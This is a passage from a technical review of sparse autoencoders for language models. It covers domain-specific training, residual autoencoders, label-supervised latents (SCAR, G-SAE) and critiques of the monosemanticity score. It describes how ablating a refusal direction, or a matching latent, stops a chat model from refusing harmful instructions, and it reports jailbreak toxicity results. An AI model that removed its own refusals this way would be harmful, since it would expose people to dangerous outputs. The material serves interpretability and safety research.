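On general text, a latent for veiled threats reduces the loss only about a sixth as much as the least useful latent already in the dictionary, so training does not create one, even though 400 million tokens would contain 4,000 examples. To get the latent without changing the data, the team would need a dictionary of about 100,000 latents. Adding the comments makes the latent a thousand times more useful, but one of the least useful concepts in the dictionary loses its latent. Anything else that is common in those comments also gains latents, such as a forum's standard signature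 line.

The model assumes that each latent represents one concept and that the concepts' directions are perpendicular. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice, and absorption is one exception. But Michaud and colleagues note that the result agrees with earlier work in which SAEs learned concepts roughly in order of frequency. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites that work's estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of a billion latents.

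A larger dictionary might help even less than this estimate suggests. Some properties vary continuously, like the position of a point on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by splitting them among ever narrower latents. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single very common property of this kind used up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million represented only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and on artificial data in which the property also varied in strength, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss. Whether or not they do, adding text that contains a rare concept raises its $p_i$ directly, which makes the concept more likely to get a latent.

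### Training from scratch on one domain

The most direct method is to train the SAE only on text from the task's domain. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions with their answers, roughly 50 million tokens. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and dictionaries of 16,384 to about a million latents. Their main measure was explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Explained variance was 15 to 20% higher for the medical SAEs than for Gemma Scope SAEs across the range of L0, and the model also predicted medical text better with the medical SAEs inserted than with Gemma Scope SAEs.

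O'Neill and colleagues then examined what the SAEs still missed by fitting a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error. If the map predicts the error well, the error probably contains directions that a dictionary could have represented. The map predicted less of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's, as one would expect if the medical SAEs had latents for more of the domain's concepts. The medical SAE latents they list include ones for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while the Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison include ones for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

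These tests all use medical text, so they do not measure what the SAEs lost on other text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs both on the kind of text they were trained on and on a different kind. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on activations from Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each used 400 million tokens, one from the Pile, a general text collection, and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations. They put both datasets into the model's chat format and kept all other settings the same.

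| Trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| General text | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Chat | General text | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| General text | General text | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on, using fewer active latents. But training on chat reduced the cross-entropy increase on chat by only 0.112, while raising it on general text by 0.336.

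### Fine-tuning a general autoencoder

Starting from a general SAE avoids relearning common concepts. The methods in this section continue training such an SAE on different text. Karvonen's short KL stage also continues training an existing SAE, but it changes the loss instead of the training text.

Muhamed and colleagues designed their method for teams with very little text from their domain. In their physics experiment, they started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They used a retrieval model to turn this seed text and the documents of a large web corpus into vectors that represent meaning, then selected the documents closest to the seed text, 13.9 million tokens in all. They fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B on these documents for 1,000 steps. At the same L0, Gemma 2B predicted physics papers better with this SAE inserted than with one fine-tuned on the whole web corpus. Selecting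 documents by shared keywords gave a smaller gain, which carried over poorly to physics text in a different format.

Even within physics text, an average loss favours the common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss over the $N$ examples in a batch, where $\ell_j$ is the ordinary SAE loss on example $j$:

$$\mathcal{L}_t=\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,t\,\ell_j}\Big)$$

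For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is 2.43 at $t=1$ and approaches 3 as $t$ grows, so training concentrates on the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst. These examples may contain rare concepts, or they may just be odd or garbled text. In the physics experiment, a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted more accurately where the latents fire after tilted training. Ordinary fine-tuning on physics text had improved the model's predictions without making the latents any easier to describe than those of the comparison SAE.

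Fine-tuning an SAE on one domain for long enough makes it worse at reconstructing general text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B on a billion tokens from each of several domains. Fine-tuning on chemistry raised its explained variance from 0.571 to 0.837 on chemistry text but lowered it from 0.719 to 0.448 on general text, where L0 also nearly doubled.

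A small amount of fine-tuning may hardly change an SAE's latents. *Domain-specific SAEs* (Drori, 2024) fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B on school and college textbooks, using 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. The model's predictions on the textbooks improved, but the SAE's encoder rows barely changed. The latents fired on the same texts as before, so their descriptions stayed the same. Drori concludes that fine-tuning on physics made all the latents slightly more suited to physics but didn't produce new latents for it.

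The same thing may explain part of Muhamed and colleagues' evidence about rare concepts. They counted how many of the rare tokens in physics papers were among the ten tokens that each decoder direction promotes most, and the physics SAE covered more of them than the comparison SAE. But a decoder direction can shift towards a rare token while its latent still fires on the same texts, so a higher count does not show that the SAE detects more concepts.

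### Oversampling chosen text

Oversampling adds extra text on one topic to the general training data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a trial with Claude 3 Sonnet. The team wanted latents specific to biological weapons, but even its largest SAE, with 34 million latents, had few. The most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items in general, including bombs and drugs. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, the SAE learned latents for particular subjects within that topic, such as modifying pathogens.

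This note gives examples of latents but does not measure reconstruction on the topic or on general text. In Michaud and colleagues' model, adding a modest amount of text on the topic should worsen reconstruction of other text only slightly, because only the least useful latents are reassigned to the topic. Anthropic did not test this prediction. Drori, who published at about the same time, had not yet compared oversampling with the other methods.

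### A second autoencoder for the first one's errors

Koriagin and colleagues leave the general SAE frozen and train a small residual SAE beside it. (Residual here means the part of the activation that the general SAE fails to reconstruct.) For each activation $x$ from the domain, the general SAE gives a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with error $e=x-\hat{x}$. The residual SAE reads the same activation $x$, but its target is the error:

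$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2+\lambda S(z),\qquad x\approx\hat{x}+\hat{e}$$

Here $S(z)$ is the sparsity penalty on the residual SAE's latents, and $\hat{e}$ is the residual SAE's output. This SAE has no decoder offset, so it adds nothing when none of its latents fire.

In the worked example, the general SAE reconstructs every concept more common than 1 in 16,384 without error, so veiled threats compete only with other missing concepts for the residual SAE's latents. A real SAE also makes errors on concepts it has latents for. Karvonen found that a very simple correction removes much of an SAE's effect on predictions, which suggests that missing concepts do not account for all of the error. A residual SAE may use some of its latents for these other errors.

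Koriagin and colleagues trained residual SAEs on a billion tokens per domain. Each SAE had 1,024 latents, with about five active at a time. They compared these SAEs with full fine-tuning and with adding 1,024 new latents to the general SAE and training only those. The results for United Nations debates follow.

| Method | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text | Explained variance, debates | L0, debates |
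|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE alone | 0.719 | 50 | 0.693 | 56 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.515 | 81 | 0.850 | 50 |
| New latents in the same SAE | 0.716 | 52 | 0.774 | 64 |
| Residual SAE | 0.719 | 50 | 0.774 | 61 |

The residual SAE kept the general SAE's performance on general text and achieved about half the gain from full fine-tuning on the debates. The gain was much larger on Russian text, which the general SAE handled badly. Explained variance on Russian text rose from 0.455 to 0.725, and the model's cross-entropy with the SAEs inserted fell from 4.72 to 2.06. Three residual SAEs for different domains could also be used together with only a small further loss on general text.

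Most of the advantage over full fine-tuning seems to come from freezing the old latents. Adding new latents to the same SAE did equally well on the debates and slightly better on chemistry and Russian. However, it used more active latents in every domain and did slightly more harm on general text.

The residual SAE also needs a lot of training data. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and this reduction became minimal only after about 200 million tokens. The toxicity team has only several thousand comments, so it would have to collect or retrieve much more unlabelled text.

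Drori trained residual SAEs on the same small textbook collections and compared them with small SAEs trained from scratch. Predictions were slightly better with the SAEs trained from scratch, and with the fine-tuned SAE, than with the residual SAEs. But the residual SAEs' latents were rarer in web text and less similar to the general SAE's. Drori and a colleague also rated 100 latents of each kind for how specific they were to mathematics, without knowing which SAE each came from. The residual SAE's latents scored higher, and a repeat with biology textbooks gave a similar result. A team choosing by prediction loss alone would therefore have picked the SAE with the less specific latents. Drori did not report reconstruction on general text, which Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest could get worse with so little training.

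### Gains on a task

Training or fine-tuning on task data has so far mostly improved reconstruction. In their discussion, O'Neill and colleagues credit their medical SAEs with more precise steering, but they report no steering results. Three groups did measure task performance.

Kissane and colleagues tested steering with their two SAEs, the chat SAE and the general SAE. Earlier work had found a refusal direction in chat models, the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from a model's activations makes the model stop refusing. Kissane and colleagues instead removed the decoder direction of the latent closest to the refusal direction in each SAE. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat SAE's direction suppressed refusals better than removing the general SAE's, and slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

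The general SAE's latent often fired on words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared, while the chat SAE's latent fired at the end of a harmful request. This fits the frequency argument, since harmful text is common enough on the web but harmful instructions to an assistant are rare. The test measured only whether refusals stopped. Kissane and colleagues read some of the replies to check that the model still worked, but did not measure damage to its other abilities.

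Muhamed and colleagues ran a test much like SAEBench's spurious correlation removal. They trained a profession classifier on only biographies of male professors and female nurses, switched off the latents most responsible for its use of gender, and tested it on all four combinations of gender and profession. They specialised the SAEs by fine-tuning them on 8 million tokens retrieved using five example biographies. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing of the four groups.

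| SAEs used | Latents switched off | Classifier then retrained |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, from the cut version | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The 12.5-point gain in the first column nearly disappears once the classifier is retrained on its original data. Specialised SAEs kept a large advantage only where the general SAE had lost most of its latents. This suggests that the method helps when the general SAE lacks what the task needs and does little otherwise. Choosing which latents to switch off also relied on gender labels from the balanced test data, although training the SAEs did not.

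Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, followed up Anthropic's oversampling trial by training classifiers for harmful biology prompts on the SAE's latents. Oversampling biology text improved these classifiers on every test set except one, labelled "human". The added text and the other test sets were all synthetic, so part of the gain may come from that similarity. On prompts translated into other languages or encodings, a classifier on the latents reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one on the original activations. The SAE had been trained on a mix that was 90% biology text, but without a result for an ordinary SAE on the same prompts, it is unclear whether oversampling caused the difference. Google DeepMind's researchers also tried using SAEs adapted to chat data as detectors, with negative results.

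### Features of the model or regularities of the data

Training on a narrow dataset can also make an SAE combine concepts that the model represents separately. Suppose the model represents hostility and politics with perpendicular unit vectors $h$ and $q$, and a comment in the training data is hostile exactly when it is political. Comments that are both give the activation $h+q$. Two latents with decoder directions $h$ and $q$ would reconstruct it with an L1 penalty of 2. One latent with the decoder direction $(h+q)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, so training favors the combined latent even if the dictionary has room for two separate ones.

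Suppose this SAE receives a hostile comment about football, whose activation is $h$. If the encoder row equals the decoder direction, the latent takes the value $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the reconstruction is $(h+q)/2$. The reconstruction loses half of the hostility and adds politics that the activation did not contain. No test on the original dataset would detect this fault. In the discussion under *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, one participant guessed that very narrow training data would have this effect, because an SAE with spare latents would use them for niche combinations of concepts.

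O'Neill and colleagues' results do not rule out this possibility. About 94% of their examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, and they put all the text into one format so that the SAEs would not need many latents to represent its structure. A uniform format makes text easier to reconstruct, so some of the gain over Gemma Scope may come from characteristics of exam questions rather than from medical content. Testing the same SAEs on clinical notes or medical articles would help separate these effects.

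Muhamed and colleagues tested their physics SAEs both on papers like those in the seed text and on physics instructions, which have a different format. Training repeatedly on the seed text improved the results on papers but worsened them on instructions. These SAEs had apparently learned the template of the papers along with the physics. The SAEs trained on retrieved web text improved on both kinds of text, which is better evidence that they had learned something about the subject.

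Synthetic text has regularities that can mislead a classifier. Bricken and colleagues found that in their synthetic prompts, requests for academic formatting usually accompanied harmless questions. When they added such requests to 300 harmful prompts, the classifiers classified almost all of them as harmless. The classifier trained on the original activations failed in the same way, so the problem came from the data rather than the SAE. The SAE made the problem easier to find because the team could see which latent the classifier relied on and read the texts that activated it.

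*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) provides the narrowest example, a task-conditioned SAE trained only on reasoning prompts. Meherab and colleagues averaged GPT-2 Medium's layer 12 activations over each prompt and trained SAEs with 256 latents, 13 of them active for each prompt. Each of three sets of reasoning questions supplied 300 prompts, which were used for both training and evaluation. With almost as many latents as training examples, an SAE can fit individual prompts closely without learning general features. A probe on the latents identified the type of reasoning perfectly, but Meherab and colleagues accept that it may have relied on the format of the prompts. The formats differed greatly, with prompts averaging 22.6 words in one set and 9.6 in another.

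They also fitted a graph of how the latents influence one another, in which a weight $W_{ij}$ predicts latent $j$ from latent $i$. To test it, they set a latent to zero in the graph, without running GPT-2 again, and calculated the effect on the latents it points to. Latents with many outgoing links had 5.7 times the effect of random ones, compared with 2.5 times for latents chosen by their size. But setting latent $i$ to zero changes the graph's prediction for latent $j$ by exactly $W_{ij}$ times the value of latent $i$, and a random latent often has no outgoing links. The scores are therefore not evidence that GPT-2 uses these latents when it reasons.

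Kissane and colleagues' refusal experiment is a better test, because the refusal direction is computed from the model's activations without any SAE, and removing it changes the model's behavior. A latent that matches this direction is unlikely to be a quirk of the training text. They used linear regression to reconstruct the direction from a few decoder directions, and one latent from the chat SAE gave a closer match than 32 latents from the general SAE.

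As a control for the choice of model, they also repeated the training on the base version of Qwen, which had not had chat training. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with general text. So the choice of text mattered more than the choice between the two models. One explanation is that the base model already represents something close to the refusal direction, and that general text contains too few harmful requests for an SAE to learn a latent for it.

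Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model and dataset, so chance may account for some of the difference in the refusal experiment. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that just 30% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B appeared under different random seeds. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind Kissane and colleagues used, were more stable than TopK ones. Training several SAEs on each dataset, each with a different seed, would show how much of the difference comes from the text.

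## Training chosen latents to match concept labels

Choosing the training text makes a concept more likely to get a latent, but it does not determine which latent the concept gets or whether that latent matches the concept as people define it. Applying a label loss to a reserved latent addresses both problems.

### Labels in classical dictionary learning

The idea comes from signal processing, where dictionary learning describes a signal, such as a patch of an image, as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2008), in *Supervised Dictionary Learning*, trained a dictionary and a classifier together, so that the weights would help to recognise handwritten digits and textures as well as to reconstruct them. A review by Gangeh, Farahat and colleagues (2015), *Supervised Dictionary Learning and Sparse Representation*, sorts the methods that followed into six groups.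 The closest to a reserved latent comes from Jiang, Lin and Davis, in *Label Consistent K-SVD*, who attach a class to each direction in the dictionary. Their method minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert X-DA\rVert^2+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\lVert Q-UA\rVert^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert Y-WA\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

$X$ holds the signals, $D$ the dictionary and $A$ the weights. The first and last terms are the ordinary SAE loss. The second is the label-consistency term, in which a learned matrix $U$ maps the weights to the targets $Q$. $Q$ has a 1 wherever a signal and a dictionary direction belong to the same class and a 0 elsewhere. The third term trains a linear classifier $W$ to predict the labels $Y$ from the weights. Every direction belongs to some class, so none is free in the sense used here. There is also no encoder, so an algorithm has to solve for the weights of each new signal.

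Not every example needs a label. Wang and Gao (2013), in *Semi-supervised sparse coding*, labelled about 20% of the chemical compounds in a drug dataset and inferred the other labels partly from each compound's nearest neighbours. Gangeh and colleagues mainly criticize joint training for having many loss weights to tune and easily getting stuck in poor solutions. Lin, Yan and Tran (2025), in *Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders*, add that introducing labels too early can make the weights fit the labels and lose other structure, so they train on reconstruction first and then phase the labels in.

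### One reserved latent in a language model

Härle and colleagues brought the idea to language models with SCAR. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a binary cross-entropy on one reserved latent. They trained it on activations from block 25 of Llama 3 8B, with 24,576 latents, 2,048 of them active on each token. This L0 is unusually high. It is half the activation's 4,096 dimensions, whereas Kissane and colleagues' SAEs used fewer than 80 latents per token. Sparsity therefore puts much less pressure on each free latent to represent a single concept.

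Every token takes the label of its prompt, so even the commas in a toxic comment are labeled toxic. Suppose half of the training tokens come from toxic prompts and a comma has the same activation in toxic and non-toxic prompts. The average loss on commas is then $-\tfrac12\log f-\tfrac12\log(1-f)$, where $f$ is the latent's value on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is lowest at $f=0.5$. A token unrelated to toxicity should therefore end up near 0.5 rather than near 0, and the team has to set its threshold accordingly. Real commas differ somewhat because their activations also depend on the preceding words, so a comma after an insult carries some information about the insult.

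To test detection, Härle and colleagues fitted decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no tests of whether a latent exceeds a threshold. A tree on SCAR's latents needed up to 98% fewer nodes to reach an F1 score of 0.9 than a tree on the latents of an SAE trained without labels. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic texts found. Some saving was expected, since SCAR's tree can start with a latent already trained on the same kind of label. The more practical result was in steering, where changing the reserved latent's value lowered the toxicity of the model's text by about 15% on average and by up to 30%.

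### The reading direction and the writing direction

A reserved latent has an encoder row, which detects the concept in the input activation, and a decoder direction, which adds the concept to the reconstruction. Simple cases show that the two converge to different vectors, and what those vectors are.

The encoder row $w$ and bias $b$ give the latent's value, $f=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$. If $y$ is the label, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to $w$ is $(f-y)\,x$, the same as for the linear probe introduced at the start, because the function and the loss are the same. If the label loss alone trained the encoder row, and TopK never switched the latent off, the row would be a logistic probe. In SCAR the reconstruction error also affects the row, so it may be somewhat worse at predicting the labels than a separate probe, at least on the training data.

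For the decoder direction, suppose the latent $z$ is exactly 1 on toxic comments and 0 on clean ones, and no other latent is active. The reconstruction is an offset $b_0$ plus $z\,d$, and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-(b_0+z\,d)\rVert^2$$

On clean comments the reconstruction is $b_0$. The best single guess for a group of vectors is their mean, so $b_0=\mu_0$, the mean clean activation. On toxic comments the reconstruction is $b_0+d$, which should equal the toxic mean $\mu_1$, so $d=\mu_1-\mu_0$, the difference in means.

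These two directions can be far apart. Let activations have only two numbers. The first reflects both hostility and informality, while the second reflects informality alone. Clean comments average $(0,0)$ and toxic ones $(1,0)$, so the difference in means is $(1,0)$. Within each group both numbers have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the values follow a bell curve. With enough data, a logistic probe converges to

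$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each group. The probe gives a negative weight to a number whose average doesn't differ between the groups at all. It does so because the second number predicts the informality in the first, and subtracting it leaves a cleaner measure of hostility.

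| Direction | Accuracy when used to detect toxicity | Where adding it moves the average clean activation |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,-0.8)$, the probe | 80% | $(1,-0.8)$ |
| $(1,0)$, the difference in means | 69% | $(1,0)$, the toxic average |

The probe's direction is better for reading because it reduces the spread within each group from 1 to 0.6 while leaving the averages one unit apart. It is worse for writing because adding it makes the activation more hostile but also unusually formal, which doesn't match how the model represents toxic comments. Adding the difference in means moves the average clean activation exactly onto the toxic average, and subtracting it does the reverse.

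This also holds when the latent takes values other than 0 and 1. For any single latent, the best decoder direction is the covariance of $x$ with $z$, divided by the variance of $z$. In this example, that direction points along $(1,0)$ for any latent whose value rises with the probe's score, because $\Sigma w$ is proportional to $(1,0)$. Real activations are less regular, so the match would only be approximate.

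So a reserved latent can provide both a good detector and a good steering vector. But the team could use the same labels to fit a probe for detection and compute a difference in means for steering, without an autoencoder. Any improvement over these two methods would have to come from training the reserved latent alongside the free latents.

The label loss counteracts absorption. In the earlier construction, the toxicity latent stayed off on comments with slurs because the slur latent also contained the toxicity direction. If a reserved toxicity latent stayed off on these comments, its value would be near 0 where the label is 1, which cross-entropy penalises heavily. The loss therefore pushes the toxicity latent to stay on, and the slur latent can represent only the slur.

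The decoder direction has no such protection. Suppose a free latent fires on exactly the same comments as the reserved one. The reconstruction then depends only on the sum of their decoder directions. The reserved latent could have $(1,0)$ and the free one $(0,0)$, or the reserved latent could have $(0.1,0.5)$ and the free one $(0.9,-0.5)$. Both arrangements have the same reconstruction error and detect toxicity equally well, but steering with the reserved latent in the second arrangement would mostly change informality. With 2,047 other latents active on each token, this could partly happen in many ways.

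### From one concept to several

M-SCAR extends SCAR to several concepts by reserving one latent for each in a shared dictionary. Srivastava, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse “Conditioned” Autoencoders* and trained it on Llama 3 8B for eight concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and six emotions. AUROC was above 0.90 for toxicity and for Shakespearean style. M-SCAR detected concepts much better than a plain SAE and about as well as separate SCAR models for single concepts.

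Srivastava and colleagues also tried M-SCAR as a defence against jailbreaks, prompts written to get harmful text out of a model. Such prompts raised the unsteered model's toxicity score from 0.30 to 0.85. With the toxicity latent turned down, the score rose only to 0.45. The effect is large, but the comparison was with the unsteered model, and any reasonable toxicity direction might have produced the same result. They leave to later work the questions of how many concepts one SAE can hold before performance degrades and what happens when the concepts are closely related.

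Härle and colleagues developed SCAR into the guided sparse autoencoder, or G-SAE (NeurIPS 2025). It passes each latent through a sigmoid so that values run from 0 to 1, like the labels. The published formula applies the sigmoid after TopK, which would give every latent that TopK set to zero a value of 0.5, so the code presumably handles those latents separately. The condition loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the binary cross-entropy averaged over the reserved latents, and the total loss is $\mathcal{L}_r+\mathcal{L}_c$, with equal weights by default. $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared length of the activation. This scaling keeps the two terms within a similar range, but they still conflict. In earlier trials, a higher weight on the labels isolated the concepts better but made reconstruction slightly worse.

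The main experiments again used Llama 3 8B and SAEs with 24,576 latents, 2,048 of them active, but at earlier blocks. Härle and colleagues trained separate SAEs on three datasets. One contains toxic and non-toxic text, and another pairs lines of Shakespeare with modern versions. The third labels individual words as one of 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers, which avoids the toxic comma problem. The baseline was a plain SAE trained on the same data without $\mathcal{L}_c$. This comparison is a well-controlled test of the label loss, but most people would not download and use an SAE trained only on a small labelled dataset.

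For each of the 26 concepts, the single most informative latent, as identified by a decision tree, was the one Härle and colleagues had reserved for that concept. The privacy concepts did not separate completely. The latents for first names and last names each fired weakly on the other kind of name, but neither fired on words without private information.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* describes a later method, for models that handle images and text, that selects the free latents more carefully. It starts from a trained SAE, prunes latents that are hard to interpret or steer with, and adds a small block of latents for named concepts. The labelled block guarantees that the wanted concepts are present, and the remaining SAE latents can still reveal other concepts.

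### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

A latent is monosemantic if it represents only one concept. Härle and colleagues introduced the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) alongside G-SAE to measure this. They calculate it from decision trees on labelled examples, half of which contain the concept.

A tree with a single question finds the latent that best separates the two halves. Its accuracy, $a_0$, is the capacity. Removing that latent and fitting a new tree gives the accuracy of the next best one, $a_1$. The local score is twice the drop, so it equals 1 when a perfect latent leaves only guesswork behind:

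$$\text{local}=2\,(a_0-a_1)$$

Larger trees then combine more and more latents, with accuracies $c_1,\dots,c_n$, until they classify almost perfectly. The global score is high when the extra latents add little:

$$\text{global}=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-a_0),\qquad \text{FMS}=a_0\times\frac{\text{local}+\text{global}}{2}$$

Härle and colleagues illustrate the score with a public SAE for Llama 3 8B, trained without labels on 8.5 billion tokens. Its capacity is 0.75. Removing the best latent lowers accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.70, which gives a local score of 0.10 and means that another latent carries nearly the same information. Larger trees beat the single latent by 0.21 on average, reaching about 0.96, which gives a global score of 0.79. The SAE as a whole therefore represents these concepts well but spreads them over many latents. The combined score is $0.75\times(0.10+0.79)/2\approx0.33$.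 The reported score is 0.34, which matches the average when the three datasets are scored separately.

Scores for the three datasets follow, with capacity in parentheses. The last column shows the public SAE after further training with the label loss.

| | Plain SAE | G-SAE | Public SAE | Public SAE, then trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 (0.69) | 0.37 (0.78) | 0.42 (0.79) | 0.49 (0.83) |
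| Shakespearean style | 0.28 (0.69) | 0.57 (0.89) | 0.37 (0.81) | 0.46 (0.86) |
| Privacy | 0.28 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.91) | 0.24 (0.64) | 0.33 (0.76) |

The label loss raised the average score from 0.27 for the plain SAE to 0.52. The plain SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of one reserved latent. The gain was smallest for toxicity. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity is too broad for one latent and that separate labels for hate speech or profanity might work better. G-SAE's second-best toxicity latent fired mainly on swear words, which fits this explanation.

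The public SAE beat G-SAE on toxicity without any labels. The comparison is not controlled, because the public SAE was wider and was trained on far more text, but it suggests that the plain SAE in the first column was a weak baseline for toxicity. G-SAE still led the public SAE by a large margin on style and privacy.

The accuracy that remains after removing the reserved latent can also be calculated from the local scores. For toxicity, it is 0.78 minus half of 0.14, or 0.71, which is slightly higher than the accuracy of the plain SAE's best latent. The same holds for style and privacy. The label loss therefore added a better detector but also left the concept in the free latents. Methods such as AlignSAE are designed to reduce this leakage.

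### Does the score reward the labels themselves?

One objection to these results is that the training loss and the score use the same labels. G-SAE trains a latent to predict toxicity labels, and FMS then measures how well a single latent predicts them. The test texts are new, so the latent has to generalise, but the comparison is still between an SAE trained without labels and a supervised classifier, on a classification task.

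The public SAE's toxicity score shows that a dictionary can do well without labels, so the crudest form of the objection fails. A more serious problem is that replacing the other latents with noise can raise the score. Suppose we kept G-SAE's toxicity latent, which has a capacity of 0.78, and replaced all the others with random noise. The next best latent would do no better than guessing, so the local score would rise from 0.14 to $2\times(0.78-0.5)=0.56$. The extra latents would add nothing, so the global score would be about 1. FMS would rise from 0.37 to $0.78\times(0.56+1)/2\approx0.61$, even though the dictionary would be only a probe plus noise and could no longer reconstruct anything.

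A dictionary in which every latent is noise still gets an FMS of 0.25, because its capacity is 0.5, its local score is 0 and its global score is 1. The plain SAEs scored barely above that, between 0.26 and 0.28, even though their capacities of about 0.7 show that they did contain information about the concepts. A rise from 0.27 to 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that any particular property doubled.

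Härle and colleagues also calculated the score as the harmonic mean of the local and global parts, which is close to zero when either part is. The plain SAE's average then drops to 0.03 and G-SAE's to 0.38. This corrects the low end of the scale and preserves the ranking, but it does not correct the score of the probe surrounded by noise, which would still be about 0.56.

FMS is still useful to a team that wants one latent to match its own labels. But the natural comparison for that purpose is a linear probe, and beating an unlabelled SAE is little evidence that the autoencoder was worth training. To find out whether the labels improved the dictionary, one has to measure something other than the labelled concept.

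*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) proposes scoring a latent by how coherent the inputs that activate it are, which requires neither labels nor a separate embedding model. The paper tests the score on image models and vision-language models. A similar score could help determine whether G-SAE's reserved latents are more coherent than its free ones without reusing the training labels.

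Härle and colleagues did run SAEBench on their SAEs, and concluded that the label loss leaves general performance about the same. The numbers are more mixed than that:

| | Toxicity: plain SAE | Toxicity: G-SAE | Style: plain SAE | Style: G-SAE | Privacy: plain SAE | Privacy: G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.604 | 0.692 | 0.572 | 0.688 |
| Squared error | 0.328 | 0.407 | 0.351 | 0.350 | 0.131 | 0.264 |
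| Absorption fraction | 0.338 | 0.607 | 0.425 | 0.416 | 0.061 | 0.414 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.766 | 0.754 | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.747 |

Squared error doubled on privacy and rose by about a quarter on toxicity, while the model's predictions stayed the same or improved. The sparse probing scores differed by at most 0.012, well within the 0.035 that Chanin attributes to chance, so the labels did not measurably help in detecting other concepts with a single latent.

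The absorption row is the strangest. The published table marks a higher fraction as better, but in SAEBench a higher fraction means more failures. Unless Härle and colleagues reversed the scale, the label loss made absorption much worse in two of the three SAEs. That would be consistent with the earlier argument about slurs, which concerns only the reserved latent. SAEBench tests absorption on other concepts, which still depend on free latents.

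### Adding labels to an existing autoencoder

A team can start with an existing SAE and then train it on labelled data. Härle and colleagues continued training the public SAE with the label loss for a few million tokens, and the last column of the FMS table shows the results. This approach resembles Lin and colleagues' advice to let the dictionary form before adding labels. It gave the best result for toxicity, with a capacity of 0.83, but the G-SAEs trained from scratch scored higher for style and privacy.

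One table in the paper presents this as a comparison between applying G-SAE during pretraining and applying it afterwards. The "pretraining" figures are identical to those given elsewhere for the public SAE before any labels, so the table actually compares the public SAE before and after training with labels. The comparison also lacks a control, because Härle and colleagues did not continue training the public SAE on the same text without labels. The experiments with task data show that continued training on toxic text can change an SAE even without a label loss.

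The extra training lowered the SAE's score on loss recovered, where 1 is perfect. The public SAE scored 0.991, compared with 0.976 after training with toxicity labels and 0.897 after training with the 24 privacy labels. The shortfall from a perfect score grew from 0.009 to 0.024 with the toxicity labels and to 0.103, more than eleven times as much, with the privacy labels, though Härle and colleagues regard the scores as comparable. Stopping the privacy training after 25 passes through the data instead of 100 halved its shortfall and kept most of the gain in FMS, so a team using this method should probably stop early.

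### Steering, and the baselines that are missing

To steer, G-SAE does not insert its reconstruction into the model. It takes the reserved latent's decoder direction $d$, scales it to the length of the current activation, and adds a fraction of it:

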